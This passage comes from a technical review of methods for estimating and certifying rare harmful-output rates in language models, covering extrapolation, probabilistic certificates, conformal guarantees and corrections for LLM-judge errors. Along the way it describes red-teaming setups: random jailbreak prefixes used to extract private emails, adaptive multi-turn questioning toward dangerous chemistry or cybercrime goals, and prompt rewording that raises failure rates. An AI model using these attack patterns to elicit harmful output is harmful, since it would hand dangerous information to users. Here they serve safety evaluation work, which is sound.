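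Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this pattern in security flaws in code. When a model had to complete one short expression, failures took a single form and reweighting was the more accurate method. When it had to write a whole function, failures took several forms and reweighting was sometimes far off. Their alternative uses the difference between a model before and after safety training. They apply that difference in reverse, increasing it until failures are common, then measure the failure rate and extrapolate back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled responses, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. It requires both versions of the model. Like the line of Jones and colleagues, it also assumes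 that the slope stays the same beyond the range where it was measured.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) examines the structure of rare outputs as well as their probability. Studying that structure could help a tester notice that failures take more than one form.

### Rewordings and unseen prompts

Angell and colleagues collected 25 rewordings of each request, and the estimated failure probability often varied among them by several powers of ten. They picked the worst rewording by its estimate, so some of these differences could be estimation errors. To check, they drew 100 new responses directly from the real models for 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B produced a failure on 11% of the original requests and on 61% of the worst rewordings. The shares were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the effect is therefore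 unlikely to come from the reweighting. Some rewordings soften the request, though. One about tricking a shop into a refund lost the word "trick", so helping with it may be less harmful than helping with the original.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest failure probability among the rest. They put the share of tested prompts above each level into the formula for the maximum at the start of this section. The predictions matched the other 70% well.

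This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the larger part was only a little more than twice the size of the smaller one. The split was also random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both parts, and the "unseen" prompts closely resembled tested ones. Because the method uses the observed shares without fitting a tail, it assigns zero chance to a failure probability higher than the highest in the test. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using their own estimates, instead of the fixed sentences, as the input for the line.

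### How long until the first failure

A tester can estimate how many responses a prompt will take to produce its first failure, rather than the probability of a failure. If responses are independent and each fails with a probability of 0.1%, the first failure takes 1,000 responses on average. But there is a 10% chance that it comes within the first 106, so a cautious tester would promise only about 105 safe responses.

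Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, calculate such a lower bound for new prompts without sampling any responses to them. This is difficult because many test runs end before anything fails. After 100 clean responses, the tester knows only that the first failure would have come later. If she discards these runs, only prompts that fail quickly remain and her bounds will be too low. If she treats the prompts as never failing, the bounds will be too high. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they call such records censored.

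The solution is to ask a question that a censored run can answer:

1. Train a predictor that gives a cautious number of responses for each prompt, with a setting that makes all its predictions more or less cautious.
2. Take a second group of prompts, select some of them at random with known probabilities, and sample each selected prompt until it fails or reaches a limit set in advance.
3. For each setting whose predictions lie within the limits, estimate the share of prompts that failed earlier than predicted.
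4. Use the least cautious setting that keeps this share at or below the target, for example 10%.

If the predictor gives 40 for a prompt and the run reaches 40 without a failure, the prediction was correct, no matter when the first failure would have come. The tester samples only some of the prompts, so she weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. A prompt with a one in four chance counts four times. She has to set the limits before seeing any responses, since extending runs that look suspicious would bias the estimate.

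With a 10% target, about 90% of new prompts should last at least as long as predicted, with a margin of error that shrinks as the second group grows. This holds even if the predictor is poor or the responses to a prompt depend on each other.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, complete 99,442 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier labelled the roughly 30 million responses as toxic or not. With their best way of dividing the sampling budget among prompts, the share of correct bounds stayed close to 90%. Using the predictor without the later steps gave bounds that were lower than necessary, and a cruder division of the budget gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small.

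Davidov and colleagues suggest using the bounds to limit how often users can repeat a prompt, or to choose prompts for stricter checks. But the 90% is an average over all prompts, so it would still hold if the bounds were always right for harmless prompts and always wrong for the most dangerous tenth. They warn that a tester can't select the prompts with the highest or lowest bounds and expect 90% of those bounds to be correct. The method therefore reveals little about the worst prompt. It also counts only the failures that the classifier recognises.

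### What the forecasts assume about users

Jones et al. and Davidov et al. assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Angell et al. make the same assumption when they predict risk for unseen prompts. Jones et al. hope that past traffic or a small trial release can provide suitable test prompts, but they acknowledge that this fails if users find new applications for a model or change their prompts in response to what it does.

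Someone who keeps adjusting a request until it works is searching for a prompt, not drawing one at random. At best, this search is equivalent to a larger random sample. In the invented example above, if each user's search were equivalent to 1,000 random attempts, a deployment of 100,000 users would be like one of 100 million random prompts, and the expected worst failure probability would be about 30% instead of 1.7%. A search can also reach prompts that random sampling would practically never produce, and the line can't be used to make forecasts for those.

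A tester can search for bad prompts herself, but Jones and colleagues point out that she may find failures too unusual for any user to encounter, or search in the wrong place and miss failures that users will encounter. The time-to-first-failure bound accounts for an attacker who adapts within one run, but only if the test runs include attackers of the same kind.

Another concern is how far the forecast must extend from test to deployment. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets at most about 1,000 times as large as the test. They expect the line to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, even though the extra distance looks small on a logarithmic plot. Over that distance, a bend too slight to see in the tested range could greatly change the answer, and no experiment has yet tested a forecast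 that far. Jones and colleagues also propose repeating the forecast during deployment, with real prompts and a growing sample, which would shorten the extrapolation and reveal changes in the kinds of prompts users send.

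## Which outputs a guarantee covers

A certificate is a bound on failure that comes with a proof or a stated confidence and holds whenever its assumptions do. This makes it stronger than a forecast, which extends a trend and can turn out wrong. What a certificate establishes depends on which outputs it covers and whether it bounds failure from above or below. A proof that a model fails on a prompt at least 1% of the time can show that the prompt is dangerous, but a claim of safety needs an upper bound, such as a proof that the model fails at most 1% of the time.

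### Every response to one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. They treat the possible responses as a tree in which every branch adds a token, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful responses would give the exact answer. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 128 tokens, the tree has $10^{640}$ endpoints, so their method explores only a small part of it:

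1. Pick the most promising unfinished response. The score for this combines the response's probability with how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful responses.
2. Extend it with each of the 10 or 20 likeliest next tokens.
3. If the judge labels an extended text harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

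The total is a lower bound on the true probability, and it holds with certainty. A poor score in step 1 only makes the search less efficient. But step 3 requires that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it. This is true if harm is defined by a list of forbidden words, but it may not be if a judge reads for meaning, because a response can state a dangerous myth and then correct it.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of nitroglycerin for a bomb. At temperature 0.8, a search of about 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of six in ten million on the probability of a harmful response. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful response, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 4.9%. The search refutes the claim that the model never gives such a response, but the upper bound from sampling is about 80,000 times the lower bound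 from the search. More searching can raise the lower bound but can't provide evidence of safety, because only sampling gives an upper bound.

### An average over ten requests

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language in which a tester defines a distribution of prompts. The software draws independent prompts from this distribution and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable response.

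In one experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether models reveal private email addresses. They combined each of ten requests based on emails from the company Enron with 50 random jailbreaking prefixes. For each prompt, a separate tool called Beaver calculated a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a response without private data, counting all the responses the model could give. The researchers then averaged the 50 pairs of bounds for each request and added a margin for sampling error. The results for the model Qwen3-4B were as follows.

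| Requests | Lower bound on safe probability | Upper bound on safe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Six requests | 0.76 to 0.79 | 1.00 |
| One request | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Three requests | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Median of all ten | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Average of all ten | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The median upper bound of 1.00 does not show a leak, although the model reveals private data at least 79% of the time on three of the ten requests and at most 24% of the time on six others. The paper's abstract uses the average instead and reports at least a 24% chance of a leak. That figure describes the ten requests together but is a poor guide to any one of them.

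The 95% confidence also applies to each request's interval, not to the average. Each upper bound has up to a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong could be as high as 25%, which leaves a guaranteed confidence of only 75% that all ten hold. Confidence in the average is probably higher, but the ten separate intervals aren't enough to show that.

With 50 prompts, the margin for sampling error is about 0.21 even if all 50 values are identical. The upper bounds for the three bad requests must therefore have been almost zero before adding the margin, so the model leaked data almost every time. The same margin means that a test of this size can't certify any request as more than 79% safe.

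Chaudhary and colleagues also sampled one response to each prompt with the models' default settings. The interval for the safe probability was 94% to 99%, far above Beaver's average upper bound of 76% for Qwen3-4B. They attribute the difference to Beaver considering all possible responses, while the default settings produce only some of them. This may not fully explain it, since default settings usually favour a model's likelier responses, and on three requests a leak was the likelier outcome. Either way, a certificate for one way of sampling responses doesn't apply to another.

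### A distribution of conversations

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify conversations instead of single prompts. Their main evaluation has 68 scenarios, each with a dangerous goal in chemistry, biology or cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write related but less harmful questions, kept 100, and linked those with similar meanings. They then used several sampling methods to draw 50 conversations each. A conversation counted as a failure if the judge, GPT-4o, found that any response revealed the dangerous information.

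The table shows their 95% intervals for the chance of a failed conversation about cybercrime. In the adaptive version, the next question tends to move closer to the goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Linked questions ending near the goal | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
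| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |

These are medians over scenarios, so some scenarios are worse. The way of drawing questions that is hardest on DeepSeek-R1 is comparatively easy on Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who used only random questions with jailbreaks would have a valid certificate for Claude Sonnet 4 but underestimate its risk from someone who asks a series of related questions.

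Wang and colleagues suggest that a lower bound of 40% means that at least 40% of the possible conversations can lead to a catastrophic response. This follows only if all conversations are equally likely. If a tenth of the conversations have half of the total probability, a 40% chance of failure could come from 8% of all conversations.

### A model with a filter

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) certify a model together with a guardrail, a second model that estimates how likely a text is to be unsafe. The guardrail checks each statement as the first model completes it. If the estimated risk is too high, the software deletes the statement and the first model writes a new one. To certify the combined system, Kang and colleagues run it on calibration prompts, average the guardrail's risk scores and add a margin. This gives an upper bound, which is the kind of bound a safety claim needs.

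The paper's proof supports only a bound on the average risk, because it relies on inequalities about the average of many scores. In this bound, $\delta$ is the chance that the calibration prompts were misleading. The main theorem, read literally, covers each new output, since it states that the risk of the output for a prompt stays below the bound with probability $1-\delta$.

Suppose 5% of outputs have a risk score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0. With 1,000 calibration prompts, an observed average of 5% and $\delta$ at 1%, the formula gives a bound of about 7%. The average risk is below this bound, but 5% of outputs exceed it, five times as many as the literal reading allows. In tests on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the average measured risk stayed below the certified bounds, which supports the claim about averages but not the literal reading.

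A second theorem covers several filter settings at once by controlling the familywise error rate, so an operator can choose any certified setting after seeing the results.

### What the judge and the prompts contribute

All four certificates bound how often a judge flags outputs, which may differ from how often the outputs are harmful. A lower bound on the failure rate can be too high if the judge flags harmless outputs, and an upper bound can be too low if it misses harmful ones.

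| Certificate | What the probability covers | Bound on failure | What could make it wrong about real harm in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | Lower | False alarms, or a harmful text that its ending makes harmless |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, email test | Jailbreaking prefixes for one request, and all responses | Both | A faulty test for private data, or different sampling settings |
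| Wang and colleagues | Conversations built from written questions | Both | Errors by GPT-4o, or users who ask different questions |
| Kang and colleagues | Prompts like those used for calibration | Upper | Failures that the guardrail misses, or new kinds of prompt |

In the nitroglycerin experiment, a response counted as harmful if it contained "nitric acid", "sulfuric acid" or "acetic acid". The bound is certain for that definition, but the definition also counts a warning that names one of the acids. Kang and colleagues' system can instead undercount harm, because the same guardrail filters the text and scores the result. A kind of harm that the guardrail can't recognise passes the filter and then receives a low risk score. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guardrail's quality, and that new kinds of user query could invalidate it.

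A certificate can also be correct while its label is misleading. Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated road scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was yes. In heavy rain, the certified probability of a correct answer was only 3% to 10%, and the abstract describes the other responses as "incorrect and unsafe". But a wrong answer here means declining a turn the car could have made, so the certificate is evidence of excessive caution rather than danger. In the paper's example, the response advises against turning because of poor visibility.

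### Why a guarantee for each prompt is hard

C-SafeGen's risk bound and conformal alignment both draw on conformal prediction, a family of methods that uses examples with known answers to attach a set of possible answers to each new item. If the examples and the new item are exchangeable, then

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $X$ is the new item, $Y$ its true answer and $C(X)$ the set. For a safety verdict the possible answers are "safe" and "failure", and the method clears an output if the set contains only "safe".

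Like the bounds on the time to the first failure, this guarantee is an average over all the items that could come next, so it can hold even if the method is usually wrong about one rare kind of request. A guarantee for each item would instead require

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee its accuracy on every individual item if each item is very rare. For safety verdicts, suppose a method is guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time on every prompt, for any model. Take a prompt so rare that the examples practically never include it, and two models that differ only in that the first is safe on this prompt and the second fails. The examples look the same for both models, so the method clears the prompt (declares it safe) equally often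 for both. Clearing it is a mistake for the second model, so the method can clear it at most 10% of the time for either model. This applies to every rare prompt, so the method would be nearly useless even for a model that never fails.

A tester can get around this result by sending one prompt many times, so that it is no longer rare in her data. She can also assume that similar prompts have similar failure probabilities, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

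Guarantees for groups are a partial remedy. The tester divides the prompts by language or topic before looking at the results and calibrates the method separately for each group. The guarantee then holds on average within every group, so good results in one group can't make up for bad ones in another. For an error rate of $\alpha$, each group needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ labelled examples before the method can clear anything. That is 9 examples at 10% and 99 at 1%, so fifty groups at 1% need about 5,000. A prompt of a kind nobody anticipated may not belong to any of the groups.

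A guarantee can also cover every group above a certain size, without naming the groups, by strictly limiting the overall error rate. If the overall rate is at most 0.1%, no group that makes up at least 1% of prompts can have an error rate above 10%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) showed that without further assumptions no method can do much better than this crude approach.

### Models that prove each answer

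Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, obtain a guarantee for each answer from a different kind of assumption. Their "Self-Proving" model gives an answer and then has to convince a verifier, a program that people have written for one task and analysed mathematically. The verifier may ask several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects the answer. It is sound if, for every question, every wrong answer and every model,

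$$P(\text{verifier accepts}) \le s$$

where $s$ is a small number called the soundness error. The probability covers only the random choices made during the check. The bound holds wherever the question came from, and even if the model has unlimited computing power and is built to deceive the verifier. The impossibility result above doesn't apply, because the verifier examines the answer itself and doesn't infer its quality from other examples.

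Amit and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as an average, which they call "verifiability": the share of questions, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the model convinces the verifier. The limit on the verifier's chance of accepting a wrong answer is not an average, so it still holds on unfamiliar questions, where the model may prove very little.

As a demonstration, Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer is correct. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6. It divides both numbers, and any number that divides both must also divide their difference, 18 − 12 = 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A verifier can check this short proof with simple arithmetic.

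Soundness can support a universal claim about a large set. Suppose a verifier repeats a check 30 times with fresh random choices, and each check accepts a wrong answer at most half the time. The soundness error is then at most about one in a billion. Over a million answers, the chance of accepting any wrong answer is less than 0.1%.

A larger soundness error can be misleading if the model is usually wrong. If $s$ is 1% and the model answers one question in 1,000 correctly, the verifier could accept about ten wrong answers for every right one.

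The method addresses correctness and extends to safety only where a program can check the property. A program could check that an agent's payment stays below a limit and goes to an approved account, or that a database query reads only permitted tables. It could also check a formal proof that a piece of code never writes outside its own memory. The method can still apply when a prompt has many safe responses, because Amit and colleagues extend their definition to tasks with several right answers.

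Many safety properties are hard to guarantee because they have no exact definition. Nobody has written a program that defines when a text gives real help to someone building a weapon, or when it manipulates its reader. A tester can substitute a property that a program can check, but the guarantee then covers only the substitute. For example, a verifier could establish that a response contains none of the email addresses in a file, but the response could still reveal one by spelling it out in words.

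Learning the verifier from examples doesn't remove this difficulty. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a learned verifier that never accepts faulty reasoning on any problem. The method starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers, discards those that disagree with labelled examples, and accepts a piece of reasoning only if all the remaining candidates do. The proof assumes that one candidate is perfect, so that candidate is never discarded and rejects all faulty reasoning. For a vague safety property, people would dispute whether any candidate is perfect.

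In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier is a person who can make mistakes, whereas an earlier version of the theory assumed an ideal verifier. Someone therefore has to measure how often the person accepts wrong answers, and the result is again an average over test cases.

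## How a judge's errors change rates and claims of no failures

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can correct a failure rate for those errors. But the correction doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so it can't establish that every output is safe.

### From the true rate to the flagged rate

A flagged output is either a failure that the judge caught or a safe output that it flagged by mistake. If $f$ is the true failure rate, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity, the expected share of flagged outputs is

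$$r = Se \cdot f + (1-Sp)(1-f)$$

Suppose 5 of 1,000 outputs are failures, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98. On average it flags 4 of the 5 failures and 19.9 of the 995 safe outputs, about 24 in all. The flagged rate is about 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate of 0.5%, and about five in six flags are false alarms. On average, this judge overstates failure rates below about 9.1%, where its false alarms outnumber the failures it misses, and understates rates above that.

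Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide to this distortion. The judge in the example is 97.9% accurate, while one that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate on the same outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each measures average failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. A reader would conclude that the second system is less safe, although only the judge's errors differ.

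In practice, a judge's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges, one based on fixed rules and one on GPT-4, often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates may also depend on the method of attack. Some jailbreaks add nonsense strings to the prompt, and a model may respond with irrelevant text that a judge counts as compliance.

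### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for $f$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat{f} = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, this gives $(0.0239 - 0.02)/0.78$, or 0.5%, which is the true rate. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the test as in the data used to measure them, and that its verdict on one output doesn't depend on the others.

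The estimate is exact here only because the judge flagged the average number of outputs. In a single set of 1,000 outputs, the number flagged varies by chance. About one time in six, the judge flags fewer than 20 outputs and the estimate is negative. If it flags 30, the estimate is 1.3%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same formula to the limit a tester wants to check, rather than to the measured rate. For this judge, a limit of 1% on failures becomes a limit of 2.78% on flags, or about 28 in 1,000. The 24 flags are below that, but they are weak evidence that the model meets the limit, because a model that failed exactly 1% of the time would get 24 flags or fewer in about a quarter of such tests. The tester also has to allow for errors in her estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

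### The failures that remain

Suppose people now review every flagged output without error and remove the failures. The judge catches each failure 80% of the time, so if its misses are independent, the review finds all five only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time. On average, one failure remains among the 976 outputs the judge cleared. The review cuts the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the universal claim is still false about two-thirds of the time. A 95% chance of finding all five would require a sensitivity of about 99%.

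If the five failures are all of one kind, the judge's misses may not be independent. For example, a judge might have an 80% chance of recognising that kind of failure and finding all five, and a 20% chance of missing them all.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. The probability that this judge flags none of 1,000 safe outputs is $0.98^{1000}$, about one in 600 million. A rule that accepts a set only if the judge flags nothing would therefore reject practically every safe set of this size. For such a set to have even a 50% chance of passing, the judge would need a specificity of 99.93%. If the judge flagged none of 1,000 outputs, the tester should suspect that it had stopped working or that she had measured its specificity wrongly.

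The rate and the universal claim depend on different properties of the judge. In the next table, the tester corrects the rate assuming that the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.98, but the true values may differ.

| True sensitivity | True specificity | Expected flags | Corrected rate | Chance that review finds all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 23.9 | 0.50% | 33% |
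| 0.8 | 0.975 | 28.9 | 1.14% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 23.4 | 0.44% | 17% |

When failures are rare, an error of half a percentage point in the judge's specificity more than doubles the estimated failure rate. A ten-point error in its sensitivity hardly changes that estimate, but it halves the chance of finding every failure.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested how often language models recommend films, toys and businesses that aren't in a given catalogue. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each recommended title with eight similar catalogue entries. On 201 titles that a person also checked, it made 24 errors. It flagged 16 real titles as invented and accepted 8 invented ones as real. The person counted 72 invented titles and the judge counted 80, so the judge's rate was only four percentage points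 too high.

The judge's errors almost cancelled out for the 78 toys. It was wrong about 17 of them, but its rate was off by only about one title. Ravikumar chose this judge over several text-matching rules because its errors nearly balanced, which is a sensible criterion for estimating a rate. A shop that used the same verdicts to remove invented toys from its recommendations would remove some real ones and keep some invented ones. Ravikumar also notes that a small net error is little evidence of how reliable single verdicts are.

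### Correcting with a labelled sample

Prediction-powered estimation corrects a rate without using sensitivity or specificity. The tester has people label a random sample of outputs, finds how far the judge's rate is from theirs on that sample, and subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on the whole set:

$$\hat{f} = r - (r_{\text{labelled}} - f_{\text{labelled}})$$

$r_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of the labelled sample that the judge flags, and $f_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share that people find to be failures. Suppose the judge flags 10 of 400 labelled outputs and people find 2 failures among the 400. The judge's rate is then 2 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate for the 1,000 outputs is 2.39% − 2% = 0.39%.

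A refinement called PPI++ starts from the rate that people found and lets the judge adjust it:

$$\hat{f} = f_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(r - r_{\text{labelled}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the first estimator, and with $\lambda = 0$ it does not use the judge. The tester picks the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge has little influence on the estimate. For the judge in the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.17.

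Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples and an imperfect judge, simple prediction-powered estimation has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. They also prove that the variance of PPI++ with the best weight is no larger than that of either method. The next table uses their formulas to show how many human labels each method needs, with the judge in the example, to be as precise as 1,000 labels used alone. It assumes that the labels come from a random sample and that the judge has rated an unlimited number of other outputs.

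| Method | True failure rate 0.5% | True failure rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Count failures in the labelled sample | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 870 | 370 |
| Simple prediction-powered | 4,130 | 410 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6,710 | 590 |

At a failure rate of 50%, all three corrections save labels. At 0.5%, two of them are much worse than ignoring the judge, and the third saves only 13%. At this lower rate, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate produces four times as many false alarms as there are failures, so its verdicts contain little information about the failure rate. They can still help find failures, since 17% of flagged outputs are failures, compared with 0.5% of all outputs.

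*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for the Rogan-Gladen estimator to be more precise than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even at a failure rate of 50%, where a judge helps most. At a failure rate of 0.5%, both must exceed 99.5%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models and vote for the better one. None met the condition there, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a different benchmark.

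The Rogan-Gladen estimator has a larger variance, but it still works if failures are more common among the labelled outputs than in the test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Testers often collect failures deliberately because a random sample contains so few. Suppose half of the labelled outputs are failures. The judge flags 41% of them, nine points too few, so the simple prediction-powered estimate adds nine points to the 2.4% flagged among the 1,000 outputs and gives 11.4%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.5%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations where the two sets of data had different shares of correct answers.

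### Intervals and small numbers of labels

An interval for a corrected rate has to include the uncertainty about the judge. For the Rogan-Gladen estimator, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-f)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_{\text{safe}}} + f^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_{\text{fail}}}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs in the test, and $m_{\text{safe}}$ and $m_{\text{fail}}$ are the numbers of labelled safe outputs and labelled failures. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% interval in the example would run from 0 to about 1.7%. If she measured them on 200 safe outputs and 50 failures, it runs from 0 to about 3.3%. Nearly all the added width comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, for example with ten labels of each type, to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Their rule suggests about 13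 safe outputs for every failure in this case.

The quantity $Se+Sp-1$, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe outputs as often as failures. Because the variance contains $1/J^2$, a weak judge makes the intervals very wide. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated a tenth of the votes (40 to 50 for each pair of models) as labelled, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Estimates of $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for the share of votes that Claude won were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with simple prediction-powered estimation, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. For some pairs, the intervals for the uncorrected rates never contained the true value in 1,000 random divisions of the data.

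A judge's sensitivity is hard to measure when failures are rare. A random sample of 1,000 outputs with a failure rate of 0.5% contains about five failures. If the judge flags four of five, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 28% to 99%, so its chance of finding all of another five failures could be anywhere from 0.2% to 97%. Reichherzer and colleagues had the same problem in their work on rare failures. When they labelled outputs drawn directly from the models, most of their test cases had no failures.

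A small labelled sample of safe outputs can also distort corrected rates. When Ravikumar applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to film recommendations, three of the four models got a negative rate of invented titles. The paper's figures suggest that a single mistaken verdict was enough to cause this. The judge wrongly flagged one of the 40 real films, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and those three models had uncorrected rates below that. Ravikumar instead blames the small number of invented films in the labelled sample, which was three.

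Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, does the same and reports corrected rates only to check how much the judge's errors matter. It also reduces the judge's influence by using a program to identify the violations that can be checked mechanically. The violations identified this way give a lower bound that doesn't depend on the judge.

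*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of labels by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. The method allows only error rates that the labelled data make plausible, which keeps a few unusual labels from pushing the estimate to an extreme. This restriction can introduce some bias, but it reduces the variance. In the paper's experiments, the mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike, and by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative when outputs were also grouped by how confident the judge was. These modest gains were largest when labels were scarce.

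### Calibration borrowed from another model

Labels are expensive, so a tester may want to measure a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and use them to correct the judge's results for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison between models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which have known correct answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

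| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates gave an estimate further from the true difference than no correction, and its interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge assessed Qwen's answers much better ($J = 0.38$) than Gemma's ($J = 0.09$), and dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch between the models. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the sign of the difference right, but its interval missed the true value.

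Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals, and making a weaker claim if $J$ is low or the difference is large. This check can reveal a problem with sharing a correction between models, but passing it doesn't show that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, chance could explain the difference in $J$, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. These experiments concern correct answers, but a safety judge would cause the same problem if it found one model's refusals harder to recognise than another's.

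### A gate that flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for restaurant brands in South-East Asia. They ran it through generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each. An automated gate passed or failed each conversation, and people read the same transcripts. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring patterns of failure, and the gate caught two of them. Over several batches, it caught about 18% of the patterns. The gate passed every conversation in a batch of 100, although people confirmed 23 separate defects in that batch.

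Most of the missed failures involved more than one message. In one test, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the result, a reviewer has to compare the allergy with what is already in the cart.

The evidence points mainly to a problem with how the company used the judge's verdicts, although the study's title suggests a judge that misses most problems. A language model scored every conversation, but the gate did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or gave no response, or if a fixed check failed. In one collection of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge scored 113 of those 114 as problems of "brand voice", because the only other categories on its form were the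 customer's intent and personalisation. Some notes may have been false alarms, since two people who separately read a sample of 80 conversations found failures in only 16.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can't repair the gate's result. With no flags, the formula becomes

$$\hat{f} = \frac{Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

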